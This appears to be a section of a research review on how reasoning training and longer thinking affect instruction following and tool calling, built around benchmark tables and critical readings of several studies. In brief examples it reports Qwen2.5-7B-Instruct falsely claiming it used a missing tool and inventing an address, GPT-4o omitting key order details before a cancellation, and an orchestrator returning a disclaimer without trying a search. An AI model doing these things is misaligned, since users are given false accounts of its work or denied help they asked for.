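Reasoning models train heavily on mathematics, so a poor score on a general test like IFEval could partly reflect unfamiliar subject matter. In May 2025, Fu and colleagues released MathIF, which attaches constraints to mathematics problems instead. Its 420 prompts range from primary-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad and AIME questions. A third have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. A program can check all 15 types of constraint, which resemble IFEval's and include a word limit, a required language, a ban on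 commas and a fixed closing phrase.

For a prompt with $n$ constraints, let $\mathbb{I}(C_i)$ be 1 if the response meets constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Hard accuracy and soft accuracy are then

$$\text{HAcc} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(C_i), \qquad \text{SAcc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(C_i)$$

The benchmark averages each measure over all 420 prompts and scores the mathematical answer separately. Hard accuracy is therefore the same as IFEval's accuracy by prompt. Soft accuracy resembles accuracy by constraint, except that every prompt counts equally, however many constraints it has.

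Fu and colleagues ran 23 open models from early 2025 or before. The best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.71% of the prompts. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Problems solved without constraints | Problems solved with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 67.1 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 61.4 | 68.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 62.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
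| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.6 | 60.9 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.1 | 44.0 | 59.8 | 36.4 |
| s1-32B | 21.0 | 41.8 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 9.1 | 25.6 | 46.9 | 37.1 |

The scores are low, but the table has no scores from before reasoning training, so we can't tell from it what effect the training had. The scores also vary widely among reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1-32B are the same size and both learned by imitating long chains of thought, but one has twice the hard accuracy of the other.

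Fu and colleagues also argue that models sacrifice one goal for the other. In four models they examined closely, few responses both solved the problem and met the constraints. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the overlap would be small even without one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 36% of the constrained problems and met all the constraints on 22%. If the two were independent, about 8% of its responses would succeed at both, 28% would only be correct and 14% would only comply. Adding constraints reduced correct answers in 21 of the 23 models, which is better evidence of a conflict. But this effect of constraints on mathematics doesn't show whether training in mathematics makes constraints harder to follow.

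### Fu and colleagues' training runs

To test the training directly, Fu and colleagues trained each of four small Qwen2.5 models in several ways on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The supervised runs used 18,000 correct solutions, with long chains of thought, collected from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Other runs added reinforcement learning after supervised training, or used reinforcement learning alone with a reward for correct answers. A final variant added a format reward of 0.1 for putting the thinking inside its special markers.

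The table gives hard accuracy on MathIF, in percent:

| Starting model | Before training | Supervised | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning alone | Reinforcement learning with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.86 | 7.62 | 10.48 | 14.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.86 | 7.14 | 8.33 | 7.62 |
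| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.09 | 8.57 | 7.85 | 7.86 |

After supervised training, Qwen2.5-7B's average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, while the number of MathIF prompts on which it met every constraint fell from 67 to 33. With reinforcement learning alone, the average rose to 28.4% and the number of prompts fell to 44. With both methods, the average rose to 32.8% and the number fell to 32. A fall from 67 to 33 is far too large to be chance. A fall from 67 to 44 would happen about one time in 50 if training had no effect.

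The changes in the other three rows mean almost nothing, because no training method lowered any of those models' scores by more than nine prompts out of 420 and the responses were randomly sampled. Those models also had low scores before training, so their scores could not fall much. A model that ignores every constraint will still meet some of them by accident, for example by staying under a generous word limit or not using a forbidden word. Twelve of the 16 trained models scored between 7.1% and 8.6%, which looks like the range such a model would score in. If so, supervised training may have removed nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's instruction following, and the other models started too close to that range for the benchmark to detect a loss.

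The starting models also seem to be base models, which have had little or no training to follow instructions. Developers who want a useful assistant would usually train the model further, so the runs are a poor guide to how reasoning training affects a model that already follows instructions well.

The format reward brought Qwen2.5-7B back up to 61 prompts, close to where it started. This suggests that part of the loss from reinforcement learning came from where the model put its reasoning. If a model doesn't mark off its reasoning, that text is judged as part of the answer, including every comma and capital letter. Consistent with this, the models in the main test that didn't separate their reasoning generally did worse than others of similar size. But the format reward made no difference to the two Qwen2.5-Math models, and Qwen2.5-7B scored lower in mathematics with it than without it.

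### Larger models that could already follow instructions

The clearer evidence comes from models that started well above the floor. Fu and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models from which developers had made them, using IFEval's strict accuracy by prompt:

| Instruction-tuned model | Reasoning model made from it | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|
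| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | 81.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0 | 57.1 |

All three reasoning models were trained with supervised learning on long chains of thought. They lost 9 to 13 points on FollowBench, an instruction-following test in which a language model judges the responses.

A larger comparison from October 2026 agrees. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested eight public models that other developers had trained on mathematical reasoning, along with the Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models they came from. The averages, in percent, were:

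| Measure | Before supervised training | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 |
| MathIF, problems solved | 40.6 | 65.0 |
| MathIF, hard accuracy | 50.1 | 21.3 |
| IFEval, by prompt | 71.3 | 52.7 |

In one MathIF problem, the model has to find the remainder of a long polynomial divided by $x^2 - 1$ and write entirely in lowercase. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct kept to lowercase but made an arithmetic mistake. OpenThinker2-32B, a reasoning model made from it, got the right answer, $-13x + 3$, but used capitals, both in its sentences and in calling the remainder $R(x)$.

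A useful summary is the share of problems that a model solves while meeting every constraint, since users want both. The 32B instruction-tuned model did this on 31.9% of MathIF problems. Two of its reasoning versions, s1.1-32B and LIMO, did so on 17.6% and 22.9%, despite being much better at mathematics. At 7B the share fell from 17.4% to about 13%. Only the 1.5B model improved, from 3.6% to 6.7%, because it had solved so few problems before.

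Eight models trained on code lost even more, with their average IFEval score falling from 75.0% to 45.1%. The eight mathematics models come from only three starting models, so they aren't eight independent tests, but the losses are too large and consistent to be due to chance. They are also too large for the thinking step to be the main cause, if it has about the same effect here as in Qwen3, where turning thinking on lowered the score by less than four points. Tang and colleagues' study is recent, but the Qwen2.5 family dates from 2024, and none of these studies made the same before-and-after comparison on a leading model of 2026.

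It is also doubtful that reasoning itself causes the loss of instruction following. Tang and colleagues trained three other models to estimate the nutritional content of meals from English descriptions. When they gave these models descriptions in other languages and asked for an answer in the same language, the models complied 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%. Narrow supervised training on any subject can evidently make a model ignore instructions, which is why many researchers treat the loss as forgetting.

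### Supervised training and reinforcement learning compared

The best test of this is in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-14B-Base in three ways on a set of 47,000 mathematics problems. Two versions used supervised training on correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, one on solutions written with thinking on and the other on solutions written with thinking off. The third used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

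| Version | AIME 2024 (%) | IFEval, strict accuracy by constraint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.0 | 69.2 |
| Supervised, solutions with thinking | 52.0 | 42.3 |
| Supervised, solutions without thinking | 16.0 | 41.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7 | 70.0 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning was the best at mathematics, and its IFEval score did not fall. The supervised model trained without long chains of thought lost slightly more on IFEval than the one trained with them, and it barely improved on the AIME. In this experiment, at least, the loss came from imitating another model's solutions to mathematics problems, and it occurred even without long chains of thought.

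These results call for caution because they come from one model with one run of each kind, and the supervised runs used a learning rate 50 times higher, which makes each training step change the model more. The supervised versions also scored only 2% to 3% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell factual text from invented text. Guessing should score about 50%, so the scoring software probably failed to read many of the answers. Huan and colleagues ran IFEval in different software, which may not have had this problem, but I would put less weight on the exact size of the 27-point loss than on its direction.

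The learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 8B parameters on one task at a time and measured how much their performance fell on others. Supervised training caused larger losses than reinforcement learning across tasks and model families. A lower learning rate reduced the losses, but the models then learned the new task less well, even with more training. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to the data, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from responses it has just produced. The reported losses are averages over several abilities, so they support the general pattern but don't give a separate figure for instruction following. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) describes a similar pattern after training on mathematics alone. Some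 skills fell below their starting level after supervised training, while the results after reinforcement learning were more even.

Tang and colleagues also looked at 11 public models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, starting from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B and 7B models. IFEval scores changed by an average of −0.22 points. The eight 1.5B models gained 0.6 points on average, while the three 7B models each lost 2 to 3. More importantly, the starting models had already been through supervised training on long chains of thought and scored only 36.8% and 58.8%. The result shows that reinforcement learning added little harm to models that were already weak at following instructions, which is less reassuring than Huan and colleagues' result.

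One of the 11, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, also appears in Fu and colleagues' table. It met every constraint on 61 MathIF prompts, compared with 72 for its starting model, but scored 2.2 points higher than that model on IFEval. Differences of this size between small models are weak evidence.

Companies also seldom release a flagship model trained on reasoning alone. Some add general instruction data, as DeepSeek-AI did for R1, and some now reward instruction following directly. The added data may be why R1 scored only two to three points below DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval, a much smaller gap than the losses in models trained only to imitate long chains of thought.

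### Does training for longer thinking make it worse?

Fu and colleagues argue that longer thinking contributes to weaker instruction following. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B more reinforcement learning on mathematics and varied the maximum response length. Responses over the limit were cut off and earned no reward, which pushed the model to keep its thinking short.

| Longest response allowed in training | Hard accuracy (%) | Prompts with every constraint met | Soft accuracy (%) | Average on mathematics (%) |
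|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.14 | 72 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 80 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 69 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 71 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 60 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

Soft accuracy falls at every step as the limit rises, which fits their argument, but hard accuracy does not. The drop in hard accuracy from 72 prompts to 60 would happen by chance about one time in four, and even the widest gap, from 80 to 60, would happen about one time in 16. The run with the tightest limit on thinking also lost more than seven points in mathematics.

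Their second piece of evidence is a correlation across the responses of three models, in which compliance was lower where the thinking was longer. But models think longer about harder problems, and they also follow instructions less well on them. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73% of the GSM8K prompts and 18% of the AIME prompts. The correlation could therefore come entirely from difficulty. The limit of 16,384 tokens per response may add to it, because a model that reaches the limit while still thinking can't give an answer that meets the constraints.

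Other results suggest that length matters less. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the amount of thinking and the change in score. Kwon and colleagues, who studied instructions about the thinking itself, found that compliance fell on harder questions even after adjusting for length.

Fu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of thinking length from that of problem difficulty by making a model think longer about the same problems. Each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop thinking, they appended the word "Wait", which made it continue. Soft accuracy fell steadily as they raised the number of interruptions from two to eight. They suggest that the extra text puts too much distance between the constraint and the answer, and repeating the constraint after the thinking did raise compliance in three models. However, the "Wait" test used only the 90 GSM8K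 prompts and one very small model, and a model made to continue after finishing an easy problem may produce text quite unlike its normal thinking. The result is reasonable evidence that padding the thinking weakens instruction following, but a long chain of thought that a hard problem needs could have a different effect.

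## Does longer reasoning make a model choose the wrong function or arguments?

In one experiment with small chat models, long reasoning made tool calls much worse, though the set-up probably exaggerates the effect. Models trained to reason usually choose functions and arguments about as well or better with thinking on. The evidence from longer tasks is mixed. Requiring a reasoning step lowered the scores of several customer-service agents, but thinking nearly doubled the score of a small agent that plans and delegates.

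### Six reasoning budgets

Qi gave three chat models 200 items from BFCL's "Multiple" category, where the model has to pick one of two to four functions and fill in its arguments. Each model attempted every item with six reasoning budgets, from 0 to 512 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct calls:

| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
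| 0 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 29.5 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 78.5 | 83.5 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 36.0 | 74.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 66.5 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 14.0 | 57.5 |

All three models did best with 32 tokens of reasoning, about a sentence and a half, and got steadily worse with more. By 256 tokens, both Qwen2.5 models scored well below where they had without reasoning. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

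The best reasoning budget may be even shorter. On 100 of the items, the 1.5B model scored 41% with no reasoning, 68% with 8 tokens, 69% with 16 and 63% with 32. Eight tokens is a few words, enough to name a function or a formula but not to work through a problem.

### Which errors changed

Qi sorted the 1.5B model's responses by their first error, so a call counts as having wrong arguments only if its function was right. The figures are percentages of all 200 items:

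| Budget | Correct | Wrong function from the list | Invented function | Wrong arguments | No readable call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 29.0 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 23.5 | 1.5 |

Brief reasoning almost eliminated wrong function choices, but they returned with long reasoning, along with many invented functions. Because of this pattern, Qi proposed a prompt template that makes the model name its function first.

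Wrong arguments rose from 19.5% to 32.0% at 32 tokens of reasoning, mainly because many more calls had the right function and could then fail on their arguments. Among calls with the right function, the arguments were correct 69% of the time without reasoning, 67% at 32 tokens and 48% at 256. Brief reasoning therefore helped the model choose a function but not fill in the arguments, and long reasoning made both worse.

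One test item includes two kinematics functions, one for displacement and one for final speed. With 32 tokens of reasoning, the 1.5B model correctly called `kinematics.calculate_displacement`. With 256 tokens, it wrote at length about velocity and then called `find_max_value`, which was not one of the available functions. On another item, with three weather functions, the model chose correctly with 32 tokens but called `photosynthesis.process` with 256.

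Another test in Qi's paper casts doubt on its conclusion that long reasoning actively misdirects the model. The model again reasoned freely, but the software then selected the available function to which the model gave the highest probability. With this restriction, after 256 tokens of reasoning, the 1.5B model picked the right function every time, and its accuracy rose from 25% to 58%. If the reasoning had steered the model toward other functions, it should still have made many wrong choices. The 7B model also always picked the right function, but its accuracy rose only from 18% to 33.5%, because most of its calls still had bad arguments.

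### The best budget for each item

A single best budget hides differences between items. Qi defines an item's best budget as the smallest one at which the model gets it right:

$$d^* = \min\{d \in \{0, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512\} : \text{the call is correct at } d\}$$

The 1.5B model solved 167 of the 200 items with at least one reasoning budget. The best budget was zero for 88 of these items and 32 tokens for 60, and only 19 needed more. Choosing the best budget for each item would give 83.5% accuracy, compared with 64.0% at a fixed 32 tokens, and the solved items would use 27.6 reasoning tokens on average.

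That 83.5% is a ceiling, because the model gets six attempts at each item and any success counts. The definition also favours small budgets, since an item solved at both 0 and 256 tokens counts as needing none. Moving from 0 to 32 tokens, the best fixed budget, fixed 60 items but broke 20 that had passed. Qi tried to predict which items would benefit from reasoning by measuring how uncertain the model was about the function before it reasoned, but no rule based on this beat always using 32 tokens.

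### How much the experiment can show

The baseline scores are suspiciously low. Without reasoning, the 7B model scores 40.5%, below the 1.5B model's 44.0%. *ToLeaP* (2025), which reran several tool-calling benchmarks, reports 94.5% for the same 7B model in the same BFCL category. Differences in prompts and scoring could explain a few points, but a 54-point gap suggests that Qi's direct-answer condition understated the model's ability.

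If so, most of the gain from brief reasoning came from overcoming that handicap. A model that already scores 94.5% can gain only 5.5 points, and the 7B model's best result in Qi's runs was 84.5%, at 16 tokens. The prompts also differed between conditions, and Qi doesn't report a run with the step-by-step prompt and no reasoning, so some of the gain could have come from the prompt's wording.

The 7B model's errors also point to a formatting problem. Without reasoning, it chose the wrong function on only 16% of items and almost never invented one. The other failures, more than 40% of items, came from bad arguments or unreadable output. Restricting the model to the available function names raised its score by 18 points, but wrong choices fell by only 6.5 points. That method also writes the start of the JSON for the model, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gain.

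The way tools are presented could plausibly have an effect this large. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving tools to the same Qwen3-4B model, with thinking on in both. The model scored 75.3% on BFCL's expert-written "Simple" items when it used its built-in tool format, and 96.0% when the tools appeared in ordinary instructions and it wrote the call as an ordinary reply.

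The way the models reasoned might explain why accuracy fell again as the budget grew, which the low baseline can't. Qi found that the two Qwen2.5 models reached the token limit on every item, even with 512 tokens for a request that needs one call. Qi takes this as evidence that the limit did not force them past a natural stopping point. It could equally mean that the set-up kept them from ending normally, so they finished the task and went on writing. A name like `photosynthesis.process` would make sense if the model had drifted into a different question. In the test with restricted names, the 7B model sometimes wrote the opening of a new user message where its arguments should have been, which is also typical of a model that has run past the end of its task.

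Phi-3-mini also fits this explanation. It ended its reasoning early on 68% of items at the 256-token budget, and its decline was much gentler, though it still lost 28.5 points between 32 and 512 tokens. It never fell below its baseline, but that is little reassurance because the baseline was only 29.5%.

The collapse in accuracy isn't explained by the simpler idea that long reasoning pushes the formatting instruction too far from the answer. Qi tested this on 100 items by repeating the instruction just before the call. Accuracy rose from 63% to 75% with 32 tokens of reasoning but fell from 22% to 15% with 256.

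None of the three models had reasoning training, and Qi expects that reasoning-trained models may do best at budgets well above 32 tokens. Evidence from reasoning-trained models supports this.

### Models trained to reason

In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested several reasoning models on BFCL and MetaTool, a test of choosing the right tool. In the same "Multiple" category of BFCL, Qwen3 models with 4B, 14B and 32B parameters used about 750 tokens on average and scored 90% to 93%. That is more reasoning than Qi's largest budget allowed, yet accuracy showed no sign of collapsing.

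Song and colleagues also ran the models with the thinking section closed as soon as it opened, which is similar to how Qwen3's own setting turns thinking off. Each table cell gives the figure without thinking, then the figure with it. The last column averages eight tests and leaves out two BFCL categories that have only 16 and 24 items.

| Model | Multiple | Parallel-Multiple | Multiple, from users | Choosing one tool (MetaTool) | Average of eight tests |
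|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.5 → 92.0 | 83.5 → 83.0 | 76.4 → 81.0 | 69.1 → 74.3 | 82.0 → 84.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.5 → 93.0 | 87.0 → 83.5 | 77.9 → 81.1 | 69.7 → 63.3 | 82.3 → 83.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.5 → 90.0 | 88.0 → 85.0 | 81.3 → 80.7 | 72.3 → 64.8 | 83.7 → 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 23.5 → 61.0 | 5.0 → 38.0 | 20.1 → 41.7 | 57.4 → 63.2 | 29.1 → 56.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.5 → 88.0 | 68.5 → 77.5 | 66.3 → 72.6 | 76.3 → 77.7 | 71.2 → 80.9 |

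Thinking helped every model in the category that Qi used. For Qwen3, the average gain from thinking shrank from about 3 points at 4B to nothing at 32B. With thinking, the two larger models did worse at making several calls from a choice of functions, but only by six or seven items out of 200. They also lost 6 to 8 points at choosing a single tool on MetaTool. This is the best evidence here that thinking can lead a reasoning model to the wrong tool, though it comes from one sampled run per model.

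The big gains in the last two rows are less informative. Neither model has a mode for answering directly, so closing the thinking puts them in a situation their developers did not train them for. The same applies to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which always thinks. Without its thinking, it fell from 87.5% to 37.5% on parallel requests from users, but that category has only 16 items, so the drop is eight requests. A fairer test would compare it with its separately trained Instruct version, though even that would mix the effects of training and thinking.

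Tool calling depends less on thinking than mathematics does. Turning off Qwen3-32B's thinking lowered its AIME 2024 score from 75.8% to 23.3% but did not change its tool-calling average.

Taheri and colleagues found larger gains in the smaller Qwen3 models when they switched thinking on. They presented the tools as ordinary instructions in both modes. The scores are averages over four BFCL categories, in percent:

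| Model | Expert-written items, off | Expert-written items, on | Items from users, off | Items from users, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.3 | 76.5 | 22.9 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.9 | 94.1 | 74.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.8 | 94.9 | 74.5 | 83.3 |

The scores on users' items weight all four categories equally, so half of each average comes from just 40 items. On expert-written items, the gains for models larger than 0.6B are small, and in another table in the same paper, the 1.7B model scores 82.8% both with and without thinking. The smallest model's gains are too large to dismiss, and thinking also reduced the accuracy it lost when the researchers compressed its weights to save memory. Compression cut its score on expert-written items from 62.3% to 16.8% without thinking, but only from 76.4% to 69.2% with thinking.

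Even where thinking helps on average, a model can reach the right call and then abandon it after more reasoning. In an example from Song and colleagues, a user describes one circle by its radius, 5, and wants its area and perimeter, then describes another by its diameter, 10, and wants its circumference. Qwen3-4B works out the right functions, but then keeps reasoning about whether a circle has a perimeter, whether the user made a mistake, and whether to calculate the same circumference twice. It would have made the correct calls if its thinking had ended at the right moment.

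To measure how often this happens, Song and colleagues stopped Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning at every sentence boundary and checked whether any of the resulting calls was right. On expert-written BFCL items, choosing the best stopping point in hindsight reduced the error rate from about 9% to 5%. Some of these successes must be luck, because trying every stopping point gives the model many attempts. They also tested a rule that needs no hindsight and stops the reasoning once the model is nearly as likely to stop as to continue. With this rule, average accuracy on the tool tests rose by 1.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking but fell by 0.1 to 6.5 points for the other five models. Overthinking does ruin some correct calls, but simply cutting the reasoning short seems to lose about as many as it saves.

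Training can impair a model's choice of functions or arguments much more than longer reasoning does. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B scores 96.0% on the "Multiple" category, while Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model trained heavily to prove theorems, scores 9.0%.

### A forced reasoning step in customer service

Choosing one function from a short list is much simpler than most agent work. Tau-bench tests agents in longer conversations, where they follow a company's policies, talk to a simulated customer and use tools to look up and change records. An attempt passes if the database ends up in the right state.

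Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, tested five models on tau-bench with and without a "think" tool. This tool does nothing except let the agent write a private note, which it can read later and the customer can't see. In the forced condition, the agent had to use it before every step. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed, over three runs of each task:

| Model | Retail, no think tool | Retail, forced | Airline, no think tool | Airline, forced |
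|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1 | 59.7 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 | 65.5 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 | 69.6 | 50.7 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8 | 66.7 | 45.3 | 40.7 |

Scores fell in eight of the ten comparisons. The airline results are noisy because that set has only 50 tasks, but four of the five models also lost 4 to 8 points on the larger retail set. On a third set, made up of phone tasks, the changes were smaller, with three of the same models gaining and two losing.

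These results are weak evidence about the effect of built-in thinking. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b already think before they act, so the tool gives them a second layer of reasoning. It also adds a compulsory step to the conversation, even when there is nothing to work out. The comparison is closer to a test of prompted reasoning than to a test of switching built-in thinking on and off.

A check of function names and arguments would miss these failures. In one retail task, a customer wants to return some items and cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger order, but the shop's system can only cancel whole orders. Without the think tool, GPT-4o told the customer this, and the customer decided to keep the order. With the tool, GPT-4o noted the order details privately and asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the rest of the order. The customer agreed. The resulting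 cancellation would be a valid call made with the customer's consent, but it would still be the wrong action.

To test whether missing information causes such errors, Li, Oh and colleagues took failed conversations and, just before the customer's last decision, added the information the agent had left out. This corrected the agent's first change to the database in 11.7% of cases. Lengthening the message without adding that information corrected 6.1%. The difference supports their explanation, but most failures remained, so missing information can't be the whole cause. A prompt telling the agents to share such information helped more. With the think tool still required, it raised GPT-4o's combined pass rate from 52.3% to 57.6%, close to its 57.8% without the tool.

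### Three ways thinking misled a small orchestrator

Built-in thinking did much better in a study of an agent that plans a task and delegates parts of it to other agents. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, used Qwen3-8B as an orchestrator that could send work to three sub-agents, which search the web, run code and read files. Turning on the orchestrator's thinking raised accuracy from 12.7% to 23.0% on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that often require tools, and from 42.4% to 58.6% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

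Żywot and colleagues also looked for cases where the orchestrator succeeded without thinking and failed with it. They describe three kinds of failure:

- **Skipping a needed tool.** The orchestrator worked through a calculation in its thinking and gave a confident wrong answer. Without thinking, it had sent the problem to the coding sub-agent and got it right.
- **Distorting a search query.** It already believed it knew part of the answer, so it searched for confirmation of that belief. A plain query without thinking had found the answer in one search.
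- **Giving up before trying.** It reasoned that an old version of an online document would be inaccessible and returned a disclaimer. It never ran a search, although a search would have worked.

In the first and third cases, the thinking led to a missed call. In the second, the orchestrator called the right tool with a bad query, which is an error in the arguments. A harness would not detect any of the three, because every call the orchestrator made was valid.

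The same habits can also help. One GAIA question asks which type of model was used in two customer retention studies, one of them by the marketing researcher Peter Fader. Without thinking, the orchestrator searched in general terms and picked the first plausible model it found. With thinking, it used the fact that Fader works on probabilistic models of customer behaviour to write a more specific query, and found the right answer. In another case, the orchestrator without thinking called a nonexistent video tool 15 times in a row, while with thinking it identified the problem and found the answer through a web search.

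These are individual examples, and Żywot and colleagues don't report how often each failure happened. Thinking fixed more GAIA tasks than it broke, since the overall score rose. Fewer tool calls also often went with better results. With thinking on, the orchestrator made 5 calls across the 198 GPQA questions instead of 72, and it answered many more of them correctly. A builder therefore can't judge whether thinking has made an agent worse by counting skipped tools, unless the count also records whether the task needed the tool.

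## Do reasoning models call tools that do not exist or do not fit?

Some reasoning models call tools that do not exist or do not fit the task, and reinforcement learning on tool tasks made the problem far worse in one 7B model. The effect of thinking at run time is less clear. In one study, it made Qwen3-8B use irrelevant tools more often, while in another it nearly eliminated Qwen3-4B's tool calls when no tool applied.

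### Requests that no tool can meet

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, gave models requests they had no means of fulfilling. They took 296 tools from an existing agent-safety benchmark, in areas such as transport, finance and healthcare, and had GPT-4o write two requests for each tool. Reviewers removed any request a model could partly answer from its own knowledge.

In the no-tool condition, the user names a tool that the model does not have. For example, one user asks the model to find a restaurant's address with `get_restaurant_address`. In the irrelevant-tool condition, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model's only tool can't do it. One user wants a vehicle rerouted around road construction, but the tool recalibrates the vehicle's sensors.

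The right response in both conditions is to point out that the necessary tool is missing. DeepSeek-R1 judges each response and flags it as a hallucination if it claims that the missing tool exists, uses a tool, makes up a replacement or answers the question directly. A direct answer counts because the model could only have invented it. The hallucination rate is the share of the 296 responses that DeepSeek-R1 flags.

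Ordinary chat models fail this test too. When asked for the restaurant's address, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said it had used the tool and gave 123 Delicious St, Foodville. A harness that checks function names against a list would not catch this, because the response contains no structured call.

### Training on tool tasks, then on mathematics alone

Yin and colleagues then trained that same model with reinforcement learning on SynTool, a synthetic set of questions that require the tools supplied with them. The model alternated between thinking and tool calls, and its reward depended only on the outcome. As the reward rose, the no-tool hallucination rate went from 34.8% to 90.2%, and the irrelevant-tool rate from 54.7% to 100%. When asked to reroute the vehicle, the trained model reasoned that updating the sensor calibration might help choose the best route.

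These increases are far too large to be chance, but they are unsurprising because every SynTool question needs a tool, so training never rewarded the model for declining to call one.

To rule out this explanation, Yin and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, which involve no tools. Both hallucination rates rose again as the model improved at mathematics. In one example, a user wanted a new end date for a project called TL_001, but the only available tool changed a vehicle's route. The trained model called that tool with "TL_001" as the route name.

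The mathematics result is better evidence of a general side effect, because the model can't have picked up the habit from tool examples. But it doesn't show that reasoning is the cause. Every GSM8K problem has an answer, and a model that says it can't find one earns no reward. The training could have taught the model to always produce something, whether or not it reasoned first.

### Distilled models and thinking mode

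Reinforcement learning is only one way to make a model reason, so Yin and colleagues also compared seven pairs of finished models. Each cell gives the hallucination rate without reasoning and then with it, in percent:

| Pair | What differs | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Separate training | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off, on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
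| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off, on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507, Instruct and Thinking | Separate training | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507, Instruct and Thinking | Separate training | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | Separate training | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi K2, Instruct and Thinking | Separate training | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

Reasoning models hallucinate tools more often than their counterparts in all 14 comparisons, which would be very unlikely if they were no more prone to it. The pattern also holds in some very large models, though they hallucinate much less often than the 7B model when given no tool.

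Only the Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B rows compare the same weights with and without thinking, and most of the differences are small. With no tool, Qwen3-8B hallucinated in about 12 responses without thinking and 16 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With an irrelevant tool, the count rose from about 107 to 168, which is unlikely to be chance. Qwen3-32B went from about 15 to 26 with no tool and from 138 to 150 with an irrelevant one, and neither change would be convincing alone. The evidence that thinking at run time causes tool hallucination therefore comes mainly from one model in one condition.

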